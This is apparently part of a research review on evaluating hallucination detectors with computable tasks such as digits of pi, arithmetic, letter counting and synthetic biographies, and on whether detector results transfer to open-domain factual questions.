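A model can get a factual question wrong even if it has learned the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, they gave the model the original text up to the point where the fact appears, then had it either finish the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as encoded if most of the answers to either task were right. They counted it as known only if the model also passed four ordinary questions without that text, two of them in the reverse direction. For example, a model may correctly answer where Oasis played its first gig, but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

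GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but frontier models could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a model encodes a fact if it passes either of two tasks but knows it only if it passes all four. A model that passed each task independently with probability 0.9 would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but did not know directly. This recovery is better evidence that the models had stored these facts, although a model may sometimes infer an answer instead of recalling it.

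A model sometimes stores a fact but fails to retrieve it, and the pi task barely tests whether a detector can recognise this failure. Johnson and colleagues used the same form of request in training and in the test, so the model should have little trouble retrieving a digit it has stored. A detector could therefore do very well on pi without being able to recognise retrieval failures.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separated errors caused by missing knowledge from errors made despite having it, in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. If a model consistently failed a trivia question, they attributed the error to missing knowledge. If it consistently answered correctly, they looked for harmless changes to the prompt that made it answer wrongly, and counted those errors as made despite knowledge.

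Steering, which changes a model's activations to push it towards true answers, can test this division because it should help only if the model has stored the right answer. It reduced errors made despite knowledge by up to 22% and other errors by less than 8%. This difference supports the division, but most errors of both kinds remained, so steering cannot show which kind a particular error is.

To compute a sum, a model needs to recall only the method and some small facts such as 7 + 8 = 15. Kalai and colleagues attribute errors on such tasks to poor models, meaning models that cannot represent the right procedure or have learned it badly. Their example is counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, an error that more facts in the training text would not have prevented. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and found one D.

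Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, propose an explanation for errors in long calculations. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 about 200,000 prompts covering eight tasks, including addition, multiplication and reversing a list. At each step of an addition, a model needs to attend only to two digits and a carry. In their account, it also attends slightly to irrelevant tokens, and it writes a wrong token once these small deviations add up over the input and pass a threshold.

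They assume that the deviations follow a normal distribution and that their typical size grows in proportion to the task's length c. Accuracy then depends on two numbers fitted to each model and prompt: a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. For q = 2, their formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r × c²)).

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. If each step instead failed independently, with the same accuracy at length 100, accuracy would be 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. Accumulating noise therefore causes fewer errors in short tasks and more in long ones than independent failures would.

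The formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It did fit when the prompt made Pro follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, which suggests that Pro otherwise uses different methods for different lengths. The researchers inferred the mechanism from accuracy and did not measure the deviations directly. A version of the formula in which the deviations grow with the square root of the length fitted about as well. Bie and colleagues found largely independent carrying errors in models that wrote only the answer, so the pattern may also depend on whether a model reasons first.

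Models fail more abruptly at counting. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 126 model variants to count the letters in long rows of a single repeated letter. The models typically counted exactly up to some length, then often jumped to a round number such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was far away. Gemma 3 27B made its first error at 27 letters. One direction in its activations closely followed the count until that point, then stopped following it. A probe might detect that change, but checking whether samples agree could miss the error if the model keeps choosing the same round number.

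### When a model repeats the same error

Semantic entropy and similar methods work only if a model's wrong answers vary. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the answers apparently did not vary. Asked "What is a third divided by a half?", Llama 3.1 8B answered 6 instead of two thirds, and the semantic entropy of ten further samples was 0. The model had treated "a third" as 3 and correctly divided 3 by 0.5. A test with sums written in digits would probably not have revealed this mistake.

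The printed samples vary more than the score suggests. Only six of the ten give 6 as the answer. The other four break off before giving a result, and two of those correctly state that a third is 1/3. The clustering step still put all ten in one group. If it had put those two in a separate group, the entropy, computed from the shares of samples, would have been 0.50. The example therefore shows a weakness in the clustering as well as a repeated error.

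Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much repeated errors affect hallucination detectors. They counted an error as repeated if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. They compared each detector's AUROC on repeated errors with its AUROC on other errors. The table gives the range across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of factual questions.

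| Detector | Errors that varied | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition, because the samples all have the same meaning when a model repeats an error. The drop for probes is more informative because the definition doesn't require it. Adding a probe on a second model that reads the same answer helped, probably because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error.

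Larger models made fewer errors that varied but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more, so repeated errors made up a larger share of the total. Some of these may be labelling mistakes, which computed answers largely avoid. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, the model consistently said that fission means the splitting of an atomic nucleus, but the reference answers included "Split (album)" and "Split (song)", so its answer counted as a hallucination.

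The mix of errors also differs between models. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of cases that are hard for agreement-based detection ranged from 16% to 77% across four models. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 on errors that vary and 0.45 on errors that repeat would have an overall AUROC of 0.83 if 16% of the errors were repeated and 0.55 if 77% were. The same detector could therefore look good or nearly useless depending on which model produced the answers.

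Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude more generally in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that detection methods detect consistency rather than correctness. That conclusion is too strong for the probes Tan and colleagues tested, which still separated many repeated errors from right answers.

The pi task should produce few repeated errors, because its training text contains no false statements and the model spreads its guesses about an unknown digit over ten values. Web text contains myths and common misconceptions, and Kalai and colleagues note that models reproduce them. Agreement-based detectors may therefore look better on pi than on facts about the world. A researcher could correct for this by giving the wrong digit at some positions throughout the training text, then checking whether a detector finds those errors. Most detectors that rely on the model's uncertainty should fail, because the model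 would have learned the wrong digits as firmly as the right ones.

### Questions without one settled answer

Computable tasks usually leave out questions that people would struggle to grade, such as one of Ji and colleagues' examples, "When did McDonald's sell 1 million burgers?" The reference answer is "By 1965". Llama's samples included 1954 and 1955, which the researchers marked as hallucinations. But the question could refer to the first million burgers ever sold or to a million sold in some shorter period, and the two readings have different answers.

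Ambiguous questions are hard to remove. Calderon and colleagues started with about 5,000 candidate facts that a language model had already screened for a single, unchanging answer. They then used web searches to find questions that had several answers or needed clarification, and dropped a fact if any of its questions failed this check. About 2,200 facts remained. The share of ambiguous questions was lower than these numbers suggest, because each fact had several questions and one failure was enough to drop it. Even so, the benchmark covers only the more clear-cut questions that people ask.

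Judging an answer sometimes requires knowing what the user meant. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Their theory excludes such errors because it is based only on the prompt and the response. A detector given only the prompt and the response has the same limitation.

Facts can also change after training. If a model learned the name of a city's mayor before an election, it may keep naming the former mayor with high probability. The answer was true when the model learned it, so the model would have low confidence only by luck, unless it takes into account that mayors change. A detector that searches the web could find the error, but a test on digits of pi, which never change, would not show the benefit of catching outdated answers.

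Other questions contain a false premise, such as "After how many digits does pi start to repeat?" The correct answer is that it never does, but the grammar in the pi task doesn't allow that response. A program can still label answers to some false-premise questions. For example, it could mark an answer to "What is the prime number between 24 and 28?" as correct only if the answer is that there is none. Mixing such questions with ordinary ones would test whether a detector flags answers that accept a false premise.

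### Tools and rising difficulty

A model that can run code can compute thousands of digits of pi, so a question meant to test its memory instead tests whether it uses the tool properly. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could avoid hallucinating entirely if it used a database of questions and answers plus a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Researchers therefore need to state whether a test allows tools. If it does, they should record each tool call and its result so they can distinguish a wrong program from a correct result copied wrongly.

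Dai and Fan switched tools off for all 126 model variants. They also recorded the identifier, date and settings for each commercial model, since a provider can change a model without changing its name. These precautions make a test easier to interpret, but its results then apply to the model without tools, and people may use it with tools.

Computable tasks also have to become harder as models improve, because a detector test needs wrong answers. Dai and Fan automatically adjust the length of the rows of symbols they use. They start at about 32 symbols and draw 16 random lengths within 20% of that figure, so that a model can't pass by repeating one plausible number. If the average error is below 5% of the length, they move to longer rows. Once the model fails, they narrow down the length at which it stops being reliable.

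The most useful length for testing a detector is one at which the model gets some answers right and some wrong. In the simplified formula from Raju and Netrapalli, accuracy is 50% when c is about 1.2/√r. That gives a length of 120 for r = 0.0001, and 240 for a better model with a quarter of the noise. Setting the length separately for each model keeps the error rates similar, but the models then answer different questions, so differences between their AUROCs could come from the questions as well as from the detector.

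Choosing a length is harder when the model fails abruptly, as in counting, because it answers most rows correctly up to some length and most incorrectly beyond it.

Later digits of pi are harder for a model to produce, but only a researcher who controls the training text knows how much harder. Changing the task can also change why the model makes errors. A model that has memorized the first thousand digits might try to calculate the next ones or might guess, and a detector could work on one kind of error and fail on the other.

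### Invented biographies

Biographies of invented people fall between digits of pi and real facts. They use ordinary sentences about birthplaces, universities and employers, but a program chooses every fact and controls how often the model sees it. Nobody can learn the answers from another source, and a program can check the model's answers by direct comparison.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers on synthetic biographies, typically of 64,000 people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, including date of birth, university and employer. A program inserted the attributes into sentence templates and put the sentences in random order. For each person, the researchers held back some templates for testing, so the model could not succeed just by repeating a sentence from training.

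The model learned in three stages. It first learned how common each attribute value was, such as how many people came from Shanghai. It then made almost no progress during a plateau whose length was nearly proportional to the number of people. During the plateau, it developed the internal connections that link a name to its attributes. It learned facts about individuals only after that.

False answers appeared at about the same time as true ones. Zucchet and colleagues tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in the training text. The best possible prediction for such a person is the overall distribution of values. If 100 cities were equally common, that prediction would have an average log loss of ln 100, or 4.61. A model that put 50% on one arbitrary city and split the rest evenly would have a loss of about 5.24. During the plateau, the tested model's loss on these people was close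 to the best possible. Soon after the plateau, its loss rose above that level, so the model had become overconfident about them. Zucchet and colleagues call such overconfident predictions hallucinations.

The model was still less confident about strangers than about people it had learned. The researchers conclude that these hallucinations should be detectable to some extent, and they suggest testing detectors on the biographies. They do not report an AUROC, so it is unclear how much the model's confidence levels for strangers and known people overlap. They also expect that adding people without enlarging the network could make names harder to tell apart and reduce the difference in confidence.

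This tests something that the published pi experiment does not, because even the rarest test digits appeared a few times in the pi model's training data, and training penalised confident wrong guesses about them. The strangers never appeared in the biography model's training data, so training did not directly correct its predictions about them. A detector based on probabilities could therefore work well on rare digits of pi and less well on people absent from the training text.

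The same setup can produce partly learned facts. In one experiment with 128,000 people, Zucchet and colleagues made 8,000 "celebrities" who appeared more often. The model learned the celebrities' attributes well but got only about half of the other people's attributes right. A detector test could compare celebrities, less common people and strangers with identically worded questions.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies to study errors about facts a model has already learned. Their dataset, Biography-Reasoning, gives each person a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. It has four sets of direct questions and twelve reasoning tasks, such as deciding whether two people studied subjects in the same field.

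In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model first learned facts about some people but not others. It was then fine-tuned on questions about people it knew, except that the questions about one attribute covered only people it had never seen. On that attribute, its accuracy for other people whose facts it had learned fell to less than half that of a model fine-tuned only on known facts. Accuracy also fell on other attributes and on real questions based on Wikidata.

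Accuracy depended less on the proportion of new facts than on whether any familiar ones remained. When the researchers replaced a small part of the questions about an attribute with new facts and kept the rest, accuracy fell only gradually. When they removed the rest, even a small number of new facts caused severe errors. The model also attended less to the person's name when it answered. Adding a few familiar facts near the end of training restored this attention and reduced the errors.

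Dang and colleagues repeated the direct-question experiments with real facts and found the same pattern. This is some evidence that invented biographies can stand in for real ones. Their method could also provide a demanding test for detectors, because it produces errors about facts the model was definitely taught. However, neither biography study compared detectors. The biographies also lack many difficulties of real text, such as sources that contradict each other, and templates produce much less variety than human writing.

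### A floor on errors for facts seen once

Control over the training text also lets researchers check a theoretical prediction. Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on errors, mentioned earlier for birthdays, applies to facts without a pattern. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern someone whose birthday appears only once. Removing one statement at random has a 20% chance of leaving the text without that person's birthday. About 20% of new questions from the same source should therefore concern people whose birthdays the model has not seen. For those people, every date is equally plausible, so a model that gives a date will almost always be wrong.

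A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but then it would no longer match its training text, which gives dates. Pretraining rewards matching the text. The theorem turns this argument into a bound. If s is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by the number N of training examples, then with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

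Here E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ is the measure of miscalibration from the earlier bound. The third term accounts for randomness in the training sample. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated method can keep its error rate close to s when N and the number of possible answers are large, so the lower bound cannot be much higher in general.

The proof assumes that the right answers are random and independent, that each fact has only one wording, and that test questions come from the same distribution as training questions. As Roba and Podnieks stress, the digits of pi form a single, computable sequence, so a model that could run the right algorithm would make no errors. For a small network that cannot run it, the digits behave much like random answers, so they meet the first assumption only in practice.

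The pi task breaks the theorem's assumption that each answer has one correct wording, since every digit has 57 true replies. Kalai and colleagues expect multiple wordings to increase errors, so this should not make the theorem's minimum error rate too high. The test distribution is a larger problem. The theorem assumes that questions are as common in the test as in training, but the pi test gives late positions far more weight than training does.

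The bound is also useless for the original pi experiment because it falls below zero. A digit has only nine wrong values, so 2/E is 0.22, compared with 0.005 for birthdays. By the sampling formula given earlier, about 800 positions should appear in exactly one of the 51.2 million training examples, so s is about 0.00002. The model still made many errors, mostly on digits that it had seen several times but not often enough to learn. The bound does not include those errors, because the theorem allows for a learner that remembers every fact after seeing it once.

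A different pi experiment could test the bound properly. A program would draw one million training requests uniformly at random from ten million positions, with one fixed wording for each answer. About 90% of the requests would be for a position that appears only once. The 2/E term would subtract 22 percentage points from that figure and the sampling term another 12, so a calibrated model would be wrong at least about 56% of the time. A model that remembered every digit it had seen and guessed the rest would be wrong about 81% of the time.

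Asking for separate blocks of three digits would bring the floor closer to the error rate from guessing. Each block has 999 wrong answers, so with ten million blocks the floor would rise to about 78%, and the error rate from guessing would be about 90%. This version would be more like birthdays and would include many questions whose answers the model had never seen. Sums cannot be used this way because a model can learn a method from some sums and apply it to others.

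## Do results carry over to open-domain factual questions?

The evidence that results carry over to open-domain factual questions, meaning questions about the world on any subject, is fairly good for methods, mixed for the order of detectors, and mostly negative for trained detectors. Any of the three can carry over without the others. Suppose a researcher tests several detectors on sums and a probe does best, with an AUROC of 0.90. If the method carries over, a probe trained on labelled factual answers should also work. If the order carries over, a probe should again beat token probabilities and agreement among samples. The strongest conclusion would be that the probe trained on sums will recognise false facts without any retraining.

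### Whether a method works on both

The OpenHalDet benchmark of Li and colleagues compares the same detectors on question answering and mathematics. The table gives AUROC for two of the models it tests, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. The question-answering columns average eight datasets, and the mathematics columns average two datasets of school-level word problems. Self-evaluation is a form of P(True), and word overlap measures how similar the sampled answers are in wording.

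| Detector | Llama, questions | Llama, mathematics | Qwen, questions | Qwen, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (SAPLMA) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Word overlap among samples | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
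| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The benchmark has 17 detectors, counting two versions of one method separately. For Llama, 13 of them had a higher AUROC on mathematics than on question answering, and for Qwen, 14 did. Most methods therefore work on both kinds of task, though often not very well. Li and colleagues trained the probe separately on each dataset, so its results don't show whether a probe trained on one task would work on another.

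Part of the detectors' advantage on mathematics may come from more accurate labels. GPT-4o-mini labelled every answer, even on mathematics, where a program could have compared the final numbers. It probably makes fewer mistakes when the reference is a single number than when an answer can take many forms. Suppose all the mathematics labels were right, but on factual questions 10% of the answers labelled correct and 10% of those labelled incorrect were mislabelled. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 on both tasks would then score 0.74 on factual questions.

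Semantic entropy is the clearest exception in the table, since it was close to chance for Llama on mathematics. Word overlap scored 0.75 on the same samples, so the samples were informative and the clustering step is a more likely cause. Each response here is a whole worked solution, and two solutions can reach the same number by different steps and still be put in different clusters. The entropy would then be high even when every sample is right.

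*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.85 for semantic entropy with the same Llama model on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The problems and labels also differ, but the gap between 0.51 and 0.85 suggests that a method's details can matter more than the subject of the questions.

Competition mathematics seems harder for another method based on agreement. In this method, a second model reads several fresh samples and decides whether each one supports the text under test. *SelfCheckAgent* (Muhammed, Rabby and Auer, 2025) tests it on sentences from biographies written by GPT-3.5 and on GPT-4o's answers to 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting accurate items. For a random detector, this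 area equals the share of items that are accurate.

| Model that checks the samples | Biographies | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| None (random order) | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without reasoning | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5, with reasoning | 0.62 | 0.58 |

(The random figure for biographies would be 0.33 by the paper's table of counts, which disagrees with its text about two of the categories.)

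The different starting points explain only part of the gap. With GPT-4o as the checker, the method covers about two thirds of the distance from random to perfect on biographies and about one fifth on AIME. With GPT-3.5, it covers roughly half the distance on both, so the gap depends heavily on the checker. However, GPT-3.5 also helped label the AIME answers. Human annotators reviewed those labels, but some of its mistakes as a checker may still match mistakes in the labels.

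A low success rate would make agreement between samples a misleading sign of correctness. GPT-4o got only 14% of the AIME problems right. If it solves a given problem one time in five, most other samples will usually contradict a right answer, so the method will give that answer a low score. The two tests also differ in more than subject, because one scores single sentences by GPT-3.5 and the other scores whole solutions by GPT-4o.

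GPT-4o scored 0.94 on biographies and 0.95 on AIME at finding inaccurate items, but these scores are not directly comparable because this measure depends on the share of items that are inaccurate. A random detector would score 0.73 on biographies and 0.86 on AIME, where 86% of the answers were inaccurate.

### Whether the order of detectors carries over

Amit and colleagues checked whether the best confidence scores on SALT, their benchmark of long computable answers, are also the best on other benchmarks. For each model, they ranked eight scores computed from token probabilities on SALT, once by AUROC and once by ECE. They then compared these rankings with those on AIME and on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects.

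When SALT answers were scored line by line, the rank correlation with AIME was 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE. At 0.68, roughly three quarters of the pairs of scores are in the same order on both tasks. Agreement was weaker when single units, such as matrix entries, were scored, perhaps because AIME has only one label per answer. It also depended on how the scores were mapped to the range from 0 to 1. AUROC rankings agreed best under an S-shaped mapping, which preserves the order of the raw scores, and ECE rankings agreed best after binning.

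SALT is a poor guide to which confidence score to use on exam questions, because its results agreed only weakly with those from MMLU-Pro. It does predict well which models do best on such questions. When Amit and colleagues ranked more than 50 models by precision on SALT, the rank correlation with the models' order on MMLU-Pro was 0.84.

The answer format may explain some of this. If the scored answer on MMLU-Pro is a single letter and the letter is one token, six of the eight scores depend only on that token's probability and rank the answers in the same order. The other two reduce to the entropy at that token. The eight scores would then produce only two different rankings, which leaves very little ordering among the scores to compare with their ordering on SALT.

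The main gap is a comparison with open-domain questions that allow free-form answers, which neither benchmark provides. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the agreement with SALT is between two computable tasks. Label errors should be rare here, since a program can check both numbers and letters. The comparison also leaves out detectors based on stated confidence, probes or agreement among samples.

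Obeso and colleagues come closer to the missing comparison, though they tested only five detectors. They used two Llama models on MATH and on TriviaQA, a set of open-domain trivia questions with free-form answers. For the adapted probe in the table, they also trained small additions to the model's weights. The training data for both probes included trivia answers but no answers from MATH.

| Detector | 8B, TriviaQA | 8B, MATH | 70B, TriviaQA | 70B, MATH |
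|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted probe | 0.965 | 0.885 | 0.983 | 0.875 |
| Linear probe | 0.918 | 0.845 | 0.948 | 0.864 |
| Token entropy | 0.938 | 0.782 | 0.842 | 0.689 |
| Perplexity | 0.902 | 0.714 | 0.812 | 0.780 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.910 | 0.852 | 0.810 | 0.793 |

The adapted probe ranks first in every column, and the rank correlation between the two tasks is 0.6 for both models. Most of the disagreement comes from token entropy, which does relatively well on trivia and badly on MATH, and semantic entropy, which does the opposite. A difference in scoring may have contributed. On trivia, Obeso and colleagues scored only the words that answer the question, but on MATH they took the highest token score in the whole solution. A long solution is likely to contain at least one uncertain token even when it is correct.

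OpenHalDet has more detectors but a less suitable set of questions. Only two of its eight question sets ask open-ended questions without supplied text. Four others supply a passage or other context, and two are multiple choice. Ranking all 17 detectors by their average AUROC on questions and on mathematics gives the following rank correlations:

| Model | Rank correlation between questions and mathematics |
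|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.11 |

The detectors' ranking on mathematics would have been a useful guide to their ranking on factual questions for the Llama models, but almost useless for Qwen3 14B. On that model, length-normalised entropy rose from ninth on questions to first on mathematics, while one probe fell from fourth to last. Another probe, MIND, was in the top five on both kinds of task for all four models.

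Chance may account for some of the Qwen results. Strong models solve most school-level word problems, which leaves few errors to detect. If a test had 200 problems and ten wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.09, enough to change the ranking of many of these detectors. GPT-4o-mini's labeling mistakes could also change the ranking if they depend on features that some detectors respond to, such as length.

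Detector rankings change a great deal even between factual tasks, so a low correlation between mathematics and factual questions is not necessarily due to the computable tasks. The study by Agnimo and colleagues has no computable tasks, yet its low rank correlations, mentioned earlier, mean that only about 55% to 57% of detector pairs kept their order from one dataset to another, compared with 50% by chance.

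Results were much more stable when the dataset stayed the same and only the model changed. About 86% of pairs kept their order on long answers about Wikipedia topics, and 83% did on short factual questions. Only 67% did on answers based on supplied documents, and 65% on questions about things that do not exist. These figures come from three models released in 2023, so they may not hold exactly for newer ones.

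Label errors probably do not explain the instability. Agnimo and colleagues used a different language model to relabel the three datasets whose labels had come from one. The new model labelled fewer of the long answers as hallucinations, but the comparison between detectors hardly changed. The datasets also define success differently. On questions about invented things, for example, an answer counts as good if the model declines to accept the premise, so a detector has to predict a failure to refuse rather than a wrong fact.

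The lowest-ranked detectors varied less across models and datasets than the highest-ranked ones. Three methods measure how unusual a model's activations are, and they ranked in the bottom five in 10, 10 and 7 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. A test on one task may therefore be more useful for ruling out detectors than for choosing the best. But it can also rule out a detector that does well on another task. In OpenHalDet, a method called CCS ranked last of 17 on questions for Qwen3 8B and fourth on mathematics.

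### Whether a trained detector works unchanged

Sun and colleagues' probes, trained on isolated sums, lost little accuracy on sums inside word problems, but both tasks were addition. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between much less similar tasks in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They used three sets of general factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), one set of questions about supplied passages, one set of biology questions, and two sets of mathematical word problems. They trained a linear probe on each set, using the activations at the token that ends the answer, then tested it on the other six.

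Probes transferred well among the three general factual sets, but not between mathematics and facts in either direction. Transfer was also poor for the biology set, although its questions are factual. The difference between facts and calculations therefore does not fully explain where transfer fails, and a probe trained on general trivia may also fail on a specialised factual subject.

Azizian and colleagues attribute the failures to differences between the probes' directions in activation space. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was above 0.7 between the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, and below 0.5 for most pairs of probes. Across all pairs, similarity of direction accounted for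 35% of the variation in how much AUROC a probe lost on a new task.

"Orthogonal", meaning perpendicular, is too strong a word for directions with a cosine of up to 0.5. The main model has 3,584 activations at each layer, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore suggest that the directions have something in common. The correlation also leaves most of the variation unexplained, and it does not prove the paper's conclusion that different directions cause the failures.

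Even a probe trained on six of the seven sets had a much lower AUROC on the remaining set than a probe trained on that set. A more complex detector, which chose among 16 small neural networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six sets. But a single linear probe trained on all seven sets did only slightly worse than probes trained on each set separately, so one probe can cover both facts and mathematics if its training data includes both.

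Some information carried over to a new task. Azizian and colleagues used six of the seven sets to choose a threshold for accepting answers, aiming to accept at most 30% of wrong answers, and then applied it to the remaining set. The table gives averages over the seven choices of held-out set. Conformal prediction sets thresholds that guarantee a maximum error rate if new data resemble the old, and the cautious version allows for differences between tasks.

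| Way of setting the threshold | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 52% | 34% |
| Conformal prediction | 56% | 25% |
| Cautious conformal prediction | 24% | 9% |

If half of all answers are right, conformal prediction would raise accuracy among accepted answers from 50% to about 69%. This is based on averages, and results differed greatly between tasks. In the worst fifth of cases, the probe accepted at least 69% of the wrong answers with the default threshold, and at least 47% with ordinary conformal prediction, well above the target of 30%.

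A language model labelled the answers in all seven sets, including the mathematical ones, so Azizian and colleagues may have slightly overstated the failure to transfer. If the labelling model makes one kind of mistake on trivia and another on word problems, a probe can learn the mistakes in its training set, which helps it on that set and hurts it elsewhere. Mistakes shared between sets would instead make transfer look better. Labelling the two mathematical sets with a program would have removed this problem for them.

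Detectors can fail to transfer because they have learned to recognise a type of task. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined detectors trained on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers to questions, summaries and descriptions of structured data, all based on supplied text. Human annotators found unsupported statements in 86% of Llama 2 7B's descriptions, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

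A rule that flagged every description and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector based on internal activations, scored 0.73 on the same data. Within each of the three tasks, its AUROC was 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58, so most of its apparent success could come from telling the tasks apart. This is easy to do from activations, as a probe trained to recognise the data format of the descriptions made no errors.

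The same problem could arise in a test that mixes sums with factual questions. If the test has equal numbers of each, and a model gets 90% of the sums and 50% of the factual questions right, a detector that only distinguishes sums from factual questions has an AUROC of 0.74. Reporting AUROC separately for each kind of task prevents this.

When Dubanowska and colleagues moved five detectors from RAGTruth to SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages, the overall AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. The drop may overstate how much worse the linear probe became. Its reported AUROC matches its average recall over the two classes in most cases, which suggests the researchers computed it from yes-or-no predictions. A probe that still ranks answers well but flags almost all of them, or almost none, would then score about 0.5. ReDeEP and a neural-network probe were also near chance, but their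 AUROCs do not show this match with average recall.

These results concern faithfulness to a supplied text, so they are only indirect evidence about open-domain facts. The labels also differ: human annotators marked unsupported passages in RAGTruth, while SQuAD comes with reference answers. A detector's AUROC could fall on a new dataset partly because errors are defined differently there.

### Why one trained probe did work on mathematics

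Obeso and colleagues report a much better result. They trained probes to detect made-up names, dates, citations and similar details in long factual answers. These probes also detected wrong solutions on MATH, with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.89. This is far above chance, but their main results include no probe trained on MATH, so it is unclear how much the change of task lowered the AUROC.

Azizian and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B and found similar failures, so the choice of model does not explain the difference. The training data differ more. Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 answers by five models, mostly long ones on subjects including law, biography and science. Each long answer contains many labelled details, so the probe is trained on true and false statements from the same text, which it cannot separate by subject or type of question alone. A probe trained on short answers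 gets one label per question and can more easily rely on signs that a question is hard.

Another difference is that Azizian and colleagues used activations from the end of the answer, whereas Obeso and colleagues scored every token and took the highest score. Taking the highest score could help on MATH, because a mistake may be easiest to detect at the step where it occurs. But it also makes long solutions more likely to be flagged. Even if all the scores were random noise, the highest of 400 token scores would exceed the highest of 200 two times out of three. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, a useless probe would have an AUROC above 0.5. Testing solution length alone as a detector would show how much of the result length explains.

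This probe, like the one Yuan and colleagues trained on competition mathematics, may also be partly separating hard problems from easy ones.

Errors in the labels limit the factual half of this comparison. The language model Claude Sonnet 4, with access to web search, labelled the details in the long answers. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. In another check, the researchers inserted known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling procedure caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

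If random label errors were that common in the main test, no detector could have a measured AUROC above about 0.82, by the formula given earlier. The probes scored higher, 0.85 to 0.90, on long answers like those they were trained on. Natural errors may be easier to label than inserted ones, or the probes may have learned some of the labeller's mistakes, since the same procedure produced their training labels. Label errors are less of a problem on MATH because each solution's final answer can be compared with a reference.

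The MATH result shows transfer from facts to mathematics, but a researcher who trains a detector on sums or digits needs it to transfer to facts. Transfer in one direction does not guarantee transfer in the other. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long factual answers came within 0.05 AUROC of specialised probes on short ones, while probes trained on short answers were about 0.10 behind on long ones. Adding more short examples did not close that gap. A probe trained on sums would have even less varied examples to learn from.
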